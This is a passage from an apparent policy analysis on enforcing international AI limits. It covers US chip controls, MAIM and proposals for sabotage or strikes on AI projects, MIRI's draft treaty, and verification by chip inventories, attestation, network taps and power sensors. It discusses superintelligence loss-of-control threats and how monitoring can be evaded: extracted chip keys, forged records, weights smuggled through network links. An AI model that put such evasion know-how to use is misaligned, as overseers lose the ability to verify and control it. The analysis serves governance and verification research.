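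Washington has also restricted its friends. Its directive of 12 June barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Brazil and three other countries friendly enough to have been exempt before.

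However, the November rule exempts many American-owned buyers in those five countries. The Megaspeed affair looks worse. In the week that Commerce listed Megaspeed, Nvidia's board restored Huang, who had lost his job 11 days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, reports that the board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", and that Trump said he had felt strongly about Huang's return. Huang told Congress that Nvidia broke no trade laws, which may be true, but Megaspeed had not had a hearing either.

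The accusers do worst on independent checking. Kratsios published no evidence, and the United States denies that the WTO can review its security measures. Zafar (2026) complained in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that Commerce never explained the June directive, even to the American company involved. Megaspeed is the exception, since American agents made on-site checks with Singapore's police. China has not offered a neutral examination of Moonshot's training data, so its denial is no better tested than the charge.

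The response to K3 has been mild, since the threatened sanctions never came. The chip controls are much broader than any alleged breach, because they depend on where a company has its headquarters, not how it behaves. They also date from 2022, so the United States would almost certainly have kept them without the accusation against Moonshot. The charge of distillation gives it another public reason for the controls, whether or not the charge is true. A Chinese laboratory that stopped distilling would face the same limits on chips, so the controls give it little reason to stop. Iraq was in a similar position in 1997, when it could expect sanctions to continue even after it disarmed.

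## Proposals that would permit sabotage or strikes against AI projects

Some strategists and researchers have argued in print that governments should be ready to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI projects, in addition to using sanctions and chip controls to slow them. No government is known to have attacked another country's AI project to enforce a safety rule, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty article that would authorise such attacks.

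### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to its own destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would respond to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage.

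*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states have reason to stop their rivals from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it and kept control might be able to disarm its rivals, and if it lost control, the system might harm everyone. The paper adds that AI projects are easy to damage because they depend on large, expensive buildings, a steady power supply and many employees. It concludes that the leading AI powers are already in a position of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy.

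The proposed responses escalate from espionage, to learn what a project is doing, to covert sabotage that degrades a training run, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally physical strikes. If the threat of the more severe responses is believable, the threatened state should slow down or negotiate before any physical strike takes place.

The proposal includes several measures to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that a limited act of sabotage would not look like the start of a war. They would develop better cyber tools, so that they would not have to choose between doing nothing and using missiles, and build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. The only measure that would give an innocent state a way to clear itself is distinguishing destabilising projects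 from ordinary commercial AI, perhaps through inspections by AI systems that do not reveal the host's secrets.

Under MAIM, a state can attack based on its judgment of what a rival is trying to do, without showing that the rival broke any rule. Whether Iraq had made a "strategic decision" to disarm was a similar judgment about intent. On the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, a frightened government would also act the same way as one that merely wanted to cripple a competitor, since neither would announce its sabotage or give a reason for it.

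### Unclear red lines, hidden projects and escalation

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, argued in 2025 that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for deterring AI projects. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and there is no agreed point at which a normal product becomes an intolerable bid for power. They also doubted that sabotage would work reliably, because a government that expects to recover from an attack, or to finish its project before one comes, has little reason to stop.

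Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, made a related objection that year in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*. Intelligence agencies would mostly watch chips, buildings and electricity, but a laboratory can advance greatly through better algorithms without changing any of these. A breakthrough could also come faster than foreign analysts could make sense of it. Agencies could learn more by getting inside the laboratories, but the other side might mistake the spying for sabotage. These problems could lead a government to miss a dangerous project or to attack a harmless one.

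Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the proposal for increasing the risk of escalation. They argued that mutual assured destruction discourages both sides from attacking first, while under MAIM they would prepare attacks on each other's territory in peacetime. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war worse than the danger the attack was meant to remove.

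*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Participants who thought the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required "short-circuiting" the government's usual procedures. Exercises are weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do, but the usual procedures matter because they let sceptical departments object, as American energy experts did over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

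Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in September 2025. They argued that deterrence had always worked with unclear red lines, since Cold War rivals faced many provocations short of war. They said rivals should treat AI systems that carry out AI research without people as the most dangerous development. They also argued that large laboratories are poor at keeping secrets, so rivals would probably learn of such a project. In their view, sabotage need not begin with bombs, and the fear of it gives both sides a reason to accept verification they might otherwise refuse.

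This defends MAIM better as a deterrent than as a protection against false charges. A blurred line may make a cautious state hold back, but it also lets an accuser decide when the line has been crossed. Automated research does not provide a clear line, because laboratories automate by degrees. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large companies already claimed that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. If the evidence comes from leaks and spies, the accuser will have good reason to keep it secret, as the United States did after bombing the Al-Shifa factory.

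Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also of RAND, propose an alternative called AGI Rideout. Instead of attacking a rival's AI projects, a state would make its own AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against the rival's AI-enabled weapons. Because this strategy doesn't require accusing the rival of anything, it offers no pretext for coercion or sabotage. But it assumes that a state can survive its rival's success, which Hendrycks et al. think superintelligence might make impossible.

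### Planning for a Chinese breakthrough

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House. Stokes argues that the United States should prepare for the possibility that China reaches AGI first. One of his nine recommendations is a simulated crisis in which officials would work out when and how Washington might block a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends that Washington find better ways to track the inputs to AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

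Stokes discusses strikes on Chinese data centres as one option, including preventive strikes before AGI exists. He adds that agencies would have to weigh the risk of a general war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Newspaper reports were blunter than the recommendation itself, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

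At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This could be useful, because a government that writes down its standard of proof before a crisis will find it harder to lower the standard during one. But agencies that know which action they are preparing to justify may also start looking for evidence that fits it, as British officials feared Washington was doing over Iraq in 2002. To guard against this, they could record at the same time what evidence would rule out a strike.

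Stokes's own report weakens the case for a strike. He argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant geopolitically, because that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. He also finds that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community, at least for now. If he is right on both points, missing a Chinese project would do less harm than advocates of force assume, and a government would need more certainty before attacking.

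Stokes is open about wanting to stop China from developing advanced AI first, so the CNAS proposal is not a pretext. An agreed AI safety rule would give officials who share his aim a more acceptable public reason for the same strike.

Stokes also argues that China's alleged theft of American intellectual property would legally and morally justify stealing Chinese AGI technology. This argument uses a disputed accusation, like the one against Moonshot, to justify a new theft. International law has no general ban on espionage, so the United States might not need a legal justification. If it did, the law of countermeasures would not provide one, because a countermeasure must aim to end a breach, not retaliate for past theft.

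William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called the idea of striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, threatened that China would retaliate beyond the Asia-Pacific and that its missiles would hit the American mainland, according to SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. Hu holds no government post, but his threat shows that even a proposal to study strikes can seem threatening in China.

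### How much time a strike would buy

MAIM and the CNAS options both assume that attacks could hold back a rival's AI long enough to matter. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* tests this assumption with a quantitative model. The model projects how fast each country would reach a target amount of effective compute, which is raw processing power adjusted for better algorithms. It then removes some of the computing power and measures the delay.

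| What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Half to nine-tenths of a rival's existing AI compute | Little delay, because new chips soon replace the old |
| The main factories that make advanced chips | A peak delay almost ten times as long, if the attack comes early |
| Both | A similar peak delay that lasts for more of the race |
| Both, and then each new data centre as it opens | The longest delay |

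In none of these cases did an attack in the last year before superintelligence delay it by more than three years.

Simple arithmetic shows why destroying existing data centres does so little. Let K be a country's computing capacity, g the factor by which it grows each year, and d the share that an attack destroys. If new construction continues as planned, capacity after t years is:

K × (g^t − d)

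Suppose a country's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it. After one year the country has 1.6 times its original capacity instead of 2.5 times, which puts it about six months behind schedule. After two years it has 5.35 times instead of 6.25, and is only two months behind.

The defender can also reallocate its surviving chips. In the model, giving 90 per cent of them to the leading laboratory removes nearly all the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, that laboratory could have more compute than it had before. The model also suggests that MAIM would not be very mutual, because a Chinese attack on American compute would be almost infeasible. China has less military reach, would face more targets and relies on imported chips.

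These results assume that the victim keeps racing and that AI speeds up its own development as it improves, and the model covers only the destruction of compute. A government that slowed down out of fear would lose much more time. The paper is still a useful correction to the idea that a few missiles could stop a rival's AI project.

Its results also imply that a sincere attacker would be hard to tell from an opportunist. Attacking one illegal data centre would achieve little, so a government that really feared superintelligence would have to hit several dozen sites, which would also be the best way to cripple a competitor's technology industry. Early attacks cause the longest delays, but they come when there is the least evidence that anything dangerous is under way.

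Delay also changes the calculation of how much evidence is enough. The earlier formula justified a strike only if the probability of a violation was above C / (q × L_M), where C is the loss from striking, q the chance that the strike works and L_M the loss from missing a real violation. If a successful strike only delays the project, and the delay averts a fraction r of that loss, the threshold becomes:

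p > C / (q × r × L_M)

If C is a quarter of L_M and the chance of success is 50 per cent, a strike that would end the threat for good is justified only if the probability is above 50 per cent. If the strike would only delay the threat and avert half the loss, the threshold is 100 per cent, so no amount of evidence would justify it.

### Data centres are already targets

The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that most American and Chinese data centres are in their own countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Data centres in the Gulf have less protection. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian missiles and drones hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Data Center Warfare* reports that the attacks disrupted banks and payment services, and that another a month later damaged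 an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets.

Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes him as saying this was now "the reality we face".

Iran's strikes were wartime retaliation, not enforcement of an AI rule. They show that data centres are physically vulnerable and that at least one government is willing to hit them, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone would bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres. The damage to banks also shows how a mistaken strike on an AI site could harm people with no connection to it, since customers of all kinds share these buildings.

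### What MIRI's draft would let one state do

MIRI's draft treaty is the only one of these proposals that ties force to a written rule. The more detailed version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is meant as an illustration, and its drafters acknowledge that they are not "well-versed in international law". The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, governed by a council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, a conference of all the treaty's members would elect the other ten, and no state would have a veto.

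| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | Any member state | A concern | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days |
| Inspect a suspected site | A majority of the council | "Credible information" | Access within 24 hours |
| Call for sanctions or take away AI chips | A majority of the council | A finding that someone broke the treaty | None |
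| Sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware | Any member state | "Credible evidence" | None |
| Review the attack | A majority of the council | Not specified | None |

Under the draft, a state therefore needs the support of a council majority to send inspectors but can decide on its own to send bombers.

Article II presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. The drafters reason that nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, so a developer could be dangerous without intending to build it. That is a good reason to ban large training runs whatever their purpose. But the presumption also affects Article XII, which allows force against activities "aimed at" superintelligence. An accuser with evidence of an oversized run would not have to show anything about the accused state's aims. The draft gives no procedure for rebutting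 the presumption.

The presumption applies only to breaches of the training limits, so proof that a state had hidden chips would not by itself trigger it. A hasty accuser might overlook this distinction, and nobody would check its reasoning before the attack.

Article XII of the draft treaty lets any member state take "protective actions" against any other state or a private group, whether or not the target has joined the treaty. These include cyber operations, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. Members should normally try trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A very large cluster can pass the training limit in a few hours, so an accuser could describe almost any large run as time-sensitive. The article also permits force against a state that "imminently intends" to begin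 a forbidden activity. Webster's test requires an imminent attack, whereas under Article XII an imminent training run may be enough.

The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But the Charter takes priority over other treaties, so the draft could not by itself legalise an attack on a state that had never joined. Members might be able to consent to attacks in advance, though lawyers dispute how far such consent can go. The African Union's founding act, a rare precedent, allows intervention in a member state over genocide and similar crimes, but only after the Union's assembly approves it.

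Article XII also forbids states from using protective actions as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing "broader military objectives". This would have ruled out the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It would be much less useful against the most likely motive in an AI dispute, destroying a competitor's computing industry, because the list omits it. An attacker could do that by striking only AI hardware, which the article allows. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate might still rule out the worst cases.

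The attacker must publish a statement that names the activities and assets it is attacking and the conditions under which it will stop. It must end the operation if the agency certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. This improves on 2003, when inspectors had no power to make the United States wait before invading Iraq. But the attacker may delay the statement until "security permits", and the agency might struggle to certify that the activity has ceased at a site the attacker has just bombed.

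Members may not treat measured protective actions "as provocative acts", or respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. The council reviews each attack afterwards. If it finds the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions against the attacker or require the attacker to give up AI hardware. The draft sets no deadline for this review and does not stop the attacker from voting on its own case. Until the review ends, the victim is supposed to take the attacker's word that the attack was justified and not retaliate. A victim that thought the justification was a pretext would probably argue that the attack was not "measured" and retaliate anyway.

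Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state that feared such an accusation could not protect itself by leaving. It would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards. India and Israel avoided some accusations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by never joining it, but staying out of MIRI's treaty would not give a state the same protection. That makes sense if one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, but it also means that governments with no vote on the rules would be subject to force under them.

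### A council of fifteen or a council of two

The paper by Scher and colleagues describes a different council, which starts with only the United States and China and could add others later. They argue that these two governments matter most for AI and that a small body can change the rules more quickly. Their main text also describes enforcement more mildly than the book's version does. Countries would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" superintelligence. The paper compares this to earlier interventions against violations of arms-control and nonproliferation agreements. Osirak is an awkward precedent for that argument because inspectors there had found no violation.

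Scher and colleagues want enforcement because monitoring can expose a secret project but cannot stop a government that breaks the rules openly. Their proposal lets states keep their existing AI chips, partly to preserve the benefits of current AI. They acknowledge that a state could then break out of the agreement quickly, leaving the others little time to act. This makes rapid force more tempting than it would be under a stricter agreement. If states had to dismantle their chips and factories, one that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, and its accusers would have time to wait for inspectors.

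The council's membership affects who can abuse the rules. On a council of fifteen without vetoes, a majority could condemn an American or Chinese attack. If the United States and China were the only members, majority voting would let either block a decision against itself, and each could still act on its own suspicions outside the council. Smaller states would be more exposed, because the two members might agree to overlook each other's breaches while pursuing everyone else's.

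Distrust between the United States and China could also cause the arrangement to collapse. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume the other is hiding chips. They want inspectors to find existing chips so that neither side has to rely on the other's declaration.

### Would a licence for force invite pretexts?

In 2006, the international law professor Ryan Goodman considered a similar problem with humanitarian intervention, the use of force to protect people from their own government. Opponents of legalising such intervention without Security Council authorisation feared that aggressive states would use it as a pretext. Goodman argued that legalising it might instead reduce the number of wars fought for ulterior motives.

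He argues that the official reason for a war can restrain even a leader who never believed in it. Leaders who want a war already have other excuses, such as self-defence, so a new excuse matters mainly because it may replace a worse one. Once a leader says publicly that a war is meant to protect civilians, the leader's voters, officials and allies begin to judge it on those terms. They may object if the army does something else, and the other side can weaken the case for war by meeting the stated demand.

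The history of weapons accusations partly supports this theory. Israel and the United States have called their attacks on nuclear sites defensive without any special permission to strike, so a treaty would not be their only excuse. The Bush administration's focus on weapons also led it to the Security Council and helped bring inspectors back to Iraq, but the inspectors' findings did not stop the invasion. Leaders suffered much of the political damage later and over a different country, when memories of Iraq helped defeat David Cameron's 2013 motion on military action in Syria.

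Goodman's mechanism should work less well for AI. Leaders who justify force on humanitarian grounds ask the public to care about people in the target country, which may make the public less willing to tolerate bombing. Leaders who warn of human extinction ask the public to fear what those people are building. Voters also cannot see whether a training run was over a limit in the way they can see whether soldiers are protecting refugees. Finally, the restraint Goodman describes builds up over a long crisis or campaign, and a strike may be over before anyone has time to compare the reason given for it with the conduct.

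Covert sabotage escapes this kind of restraint, because a government that does not admit to an attack gives no reason that others could hold it to. No government has acknowledged responsibility for Stuxnet, for example. MIRI's requirement of a public statement would help if attackers obeyed it, since they would have to name a breach and a way to end it, which should be easy for an attacker with a real complaint.

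The ban on reprisals is harder to defend with Goodman's argument, which is about giving reasons, not protection from the consequences. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opportunist would gain 50 by crippling a rival's AI industry but lose 100 if the rival retaliated, so it should not attack. If the rival obeys the ban, the opportunist faces only the council's review. If the council has a 30 per cent chance of imposing a penalty of 100, the expected loss is 30, and the attack is now worthwhile. The ban does have a rationale, because fear of retaliation could also deter a state from stopping a project that really did threaten everyone.

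The ban on retaliation would probably also protect some attackers more than others. China would probably retaliate against a strike on its data centres despite the treaty, and other governments would expect this. A small state without nuclear weapons would be far more likely to comply, since it could do little else. An opportunist would therefore gain most from accusing the states least able to build a superintelligence.

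## Monitoring that yields shared evidence without serving as espionage

An innocent state could rebut a false accusation with evidence that its accuser also had to accept. For a limit on compute, most of that evidence would have to come from inside the accused state's data centres, and whoever collects it there may also learn what to steal or where to bomb. Monitoring therefore has to let an innocent state prove its compliance without letting an accuser fabricate evidence or misuse the access.

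### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this trade-off to AI. A government will accept limits only if it can see enough of its rival to catch cheating, but what it sees may also help it win a later war. If the inspecting state needs more access than the host can safely allow, the two cannot make a deal, even if both would prefer one.

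The trade-off is worst for technology that also has civilian uses. Satellites can count missile silos, which have no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside the plant and may see valuable industrial processes unrelated to weapons. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

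An AI data centre is easy to see from above, like a missile silo, but like a fermenter it may do both civilian and military work, even on the same chips. Daley points out that a monitor checking the size of one training run could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

Some measurements reveal little beyond the fact in dispute. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this method in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and add that no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will cause harm.

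### How fear of spying keeps doubt alive

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors might have been able to determine which it was, but they might also have spied. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

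Daley expects AI agreements to create a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in other countries use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Better technology can make the loop worse. Software that detects a banned training run in a set of records can also reveal secrets in them, such as the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The host must also worry about what future software will reveal in records its rival has kept.

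A pretext can rest on a real technical doubt. During the nuclear test ban debates, scientists knew that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that would make this trick easiest and treated any remaining chance of cheating as unacceptable. Once an agreement is in force, someone looking for a pretext could use the same method by calling every gap in the evidence a probable violation.

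Daley's main remedy is "filterability", his term for the principle that the host should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Such a check might have exposed the antennas that American technicians hid in UNSCOM's equipment in Iraq. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley cautions that this does not show a whole monitoring system could resist a hostile state.

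| Design | Can an innocent state prove compliance? | Can an accuser fabricate evidence or misuse access? | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | For declared chips only | Lists of sites can become lists of targets | Inspections possible now |
| Declared workloads | Only if others can check the records | Records expose customers and plans | Audits possible now |
| Signed usage records | For small jobs, if the chip's key is safe | Whoever has the key can forge records | Works on single chips, not large clusters |
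| Rerunning a sample | For declared work | Fabrication is hard; the facility could leak | Needs a jointly trusted facility |
| Network taps | For data that crossed the cables, if it keeps copies | Fabrication is hard | Design only |
| Power meters | Not from electricity use alone | Fine readings can expose secrets | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Guarantee processors | If both sides trust the hardware | Possible back doors and off-switches | Needs years of development |

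### Chip inventories and target lists

A chip inventory records how many AI chips a state has and where they are. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start immediately if they agreed to let each other's inspectors in.

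New chips could instead report their own location. A server in a known place would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, the chip's distance d from the server is limited:

d ≤ c × t / 2

If a chip replies to a signal within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres from the sender. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. This method shows only the chip's general area, so it reveals much less than a site visit.

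The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's key, because another computer can then answer for the chip from a different place. A cheating state could use extracted keys to hide chips it had moved. An accuser with the same key could answer from near a forbidden site and make it appear that the chip was there.

Even a perfect inventory of declared chips cannot show that a state has no others. To show that, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres.

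Such a registry would also give an enemy the locations of sites to attack. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, a technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China to support their own intelligence work. Those are the two governments best able to attack the sites. By contrast, Hans Blix refused to give his inspectors' findings on Iraq to intelligence agencies.

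With full sharing, neither power has to trust the technical body's summary, but the declarations could serve as a target list. The best reply to that fear is that the powers would find the important targets anyway. That is probably true of clusters of 100,000 chips, so declaring one gives away little. The reply is much weaker for clusters of 1,000 chips, which may be hard to find, because a declaration could be an enemy's only source for the address. Iran has the same problem with its uranium.

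*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, which would expose few sites that satellites had not already found. But this would leave smaller clusters unchecked, and many of them working together may be able to train a large model. A state could also reduce what inspectors see by keeping its AI chips away from military sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this among its best practices.

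### Declared workloads

Inspectors need to know what a state's chips were used for as well as where they are. They can compare the declared jobs with the hours the chips ran, a method researchers call compute accounting. If there are too few unexplained hours for a forbidden run, the state has shown that it did not carry one out on the chips it declared.

Cloud companies already keep much of the information this requires. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits of foreign cloud providers that buy American chips. The auditor would calculate each customer's total from allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics, using the same method as the earlier estimate for 1,000 chips.

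The chips' peak speed is published, and bills give some check on the number of chips and the hours used. Utilisation comes from the provider's own measurements, so a government that controls the provider can alter the figure. An accuser can also dismiss an innocent state's accurate logs as forgeries.

These records reveal who the customers are and when they are busy, which could expose a company's plans or an army's suppliers. An American audit would also give that information to the government that decides which foreign firms to blacklist.

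### Signed usage records

Chips could make the records harder to forge by signing them, which is called attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. A protected area of the chip, called an enclave, can then run an agreed program and sign the result without showing the data to outsiders.

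The arrangement depends on the manufacturer, which is a problem between rivals. China would have to trust an American company to vouch for records from China's Nvidia chips. If a chip's secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, the signatures no longer prove that the records are genuine. A government that obtained the keys could forge a signed record of a banned run, which would be more convincing than an unsigned log.

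The technology also does not yet cover the training runs that matter most. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judges enclaves better suited to limited checks on one chip than to verifying a full frontier training run. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) notes that new security features take years to develop and that commercial chip designers do not try to protect against physical attacks. A state could mount such attacks on the chips in its own data centres, because it has unlimited physical access to them.

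Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust the chip, but they are far too slow. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the time needed to prove one query to a model with billions of parameters at hundreds of seconds. They propose checking a small random sample of each calculation instead.

Ordinary chips also report their power use and temperature without signing the readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used such readings to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but detection fell to 42.6 per cent in the hardest disguised case. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could invent them or replay old ones.

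### Rerunning a sample in a trusted facility

A stronger check is to repeat some of the declared work. The state keeps the inputs, code and outputs of each job and gives inspectors a hash of them, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors later choose jobs at random. The state sends those jobs to a facility that both sides guard, where computers repeat the work and report only whether the results match.

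A small sample can catch widespread lying. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a state that falsified 0.1 per cent of its records, regardless of the total number of records.

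The same formula applies to honest mistakes. If faulty software spoils one record in a thousand, an innocent state also has a 96 per cent chance of failing at least one of 3,200 checks, and would produce about three mismatches on average. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand on how many mismatches are normal, or an accuser can publish a single one as proof of cheating.

Rounding also causes mismatches, because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the result and sometimes the text a model produces. Inspectors have to tolerate these small differences, so some cheating can go undetected. Cankaya and colleagues report that engineers can now repeat inference exactly on the same hardware with the same settings, and that in 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for doing so with one of its large models. Wider use of these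 methods would make a mismatch much stronger evidence of cheating.

An accuser would find it hard to fabricate a mismatch, because the accused state can demand that the facility repeat the job with both sides watching. The main danger is the facility, because it has to handle the state's models and data. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center", where both sides can inspect the equipment but the computations stay secret. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list small trusted clusters among the things researchers still have to build.

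### Network monitoring

Network monitors could collect the hashes without relying on the operator. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a device sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and sends inspectors only a hash of the data that passes. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the host a copy of everything the inspectors receive.

This design protects well against a dishonest accuser. The accuser cannot invent a hash, because the host has the same list, and cannot use the device to copy models or messages without the host noticing. The two sides do not need to trust any single processor. They generate the device's random numbers together, so neither can hide a message in them.

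Hash-based monitoring protects an innocent state only if that state keeps good records. The state must store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires. If it lost some of the data, it could not answer a challenge, and would be in the same position as Iraq, which had destroyed its weapons without keeping records of doing so.

The device monitors only what leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could still smuggle out up to 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact repetition of the declared work would reduce this worst-case rate. The design also depends on inspectors having found every cable and ruled out hidden radio links. No one has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

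Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction, under which chips could exchange data quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but groups could not efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to check the wiring but would not need to see any code, so an accuser would have little to misread.

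### Power monitoring

A sensor on a power cable can help tell training from inference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings from one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The inspector owns the probe, so the operator cannot simply type in false readings.

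But attackers have used physical signals like these to steal the design and weights of AI models and to reconstruct users' text, as Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge. Inspectors could reduce this danger with a cruder instrument. The probe took ten million readings a second, but accuracy barely changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter for a whole building needed only two readings a second.

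An innocent state also needs protection from false alarms. Kimpson's single-chip detector wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of five-second windows while the chip was generating text and 0.1 per cent while it was idle. To avoid an alarm every few minutes, the detector sounded one only when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows. It still caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test. Bad reference recordings can make the detector miss training, so inspectors should sometimes run known training to check that it works.

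The simulations of whole buildings include a test that limits false alarms however long inspectors watch. The test compares each five-minute window with examples of permitted work and calculates p, the chance that permitted work would look at least as suspicious. The window then gets a score:

e = 1 / (2√p)

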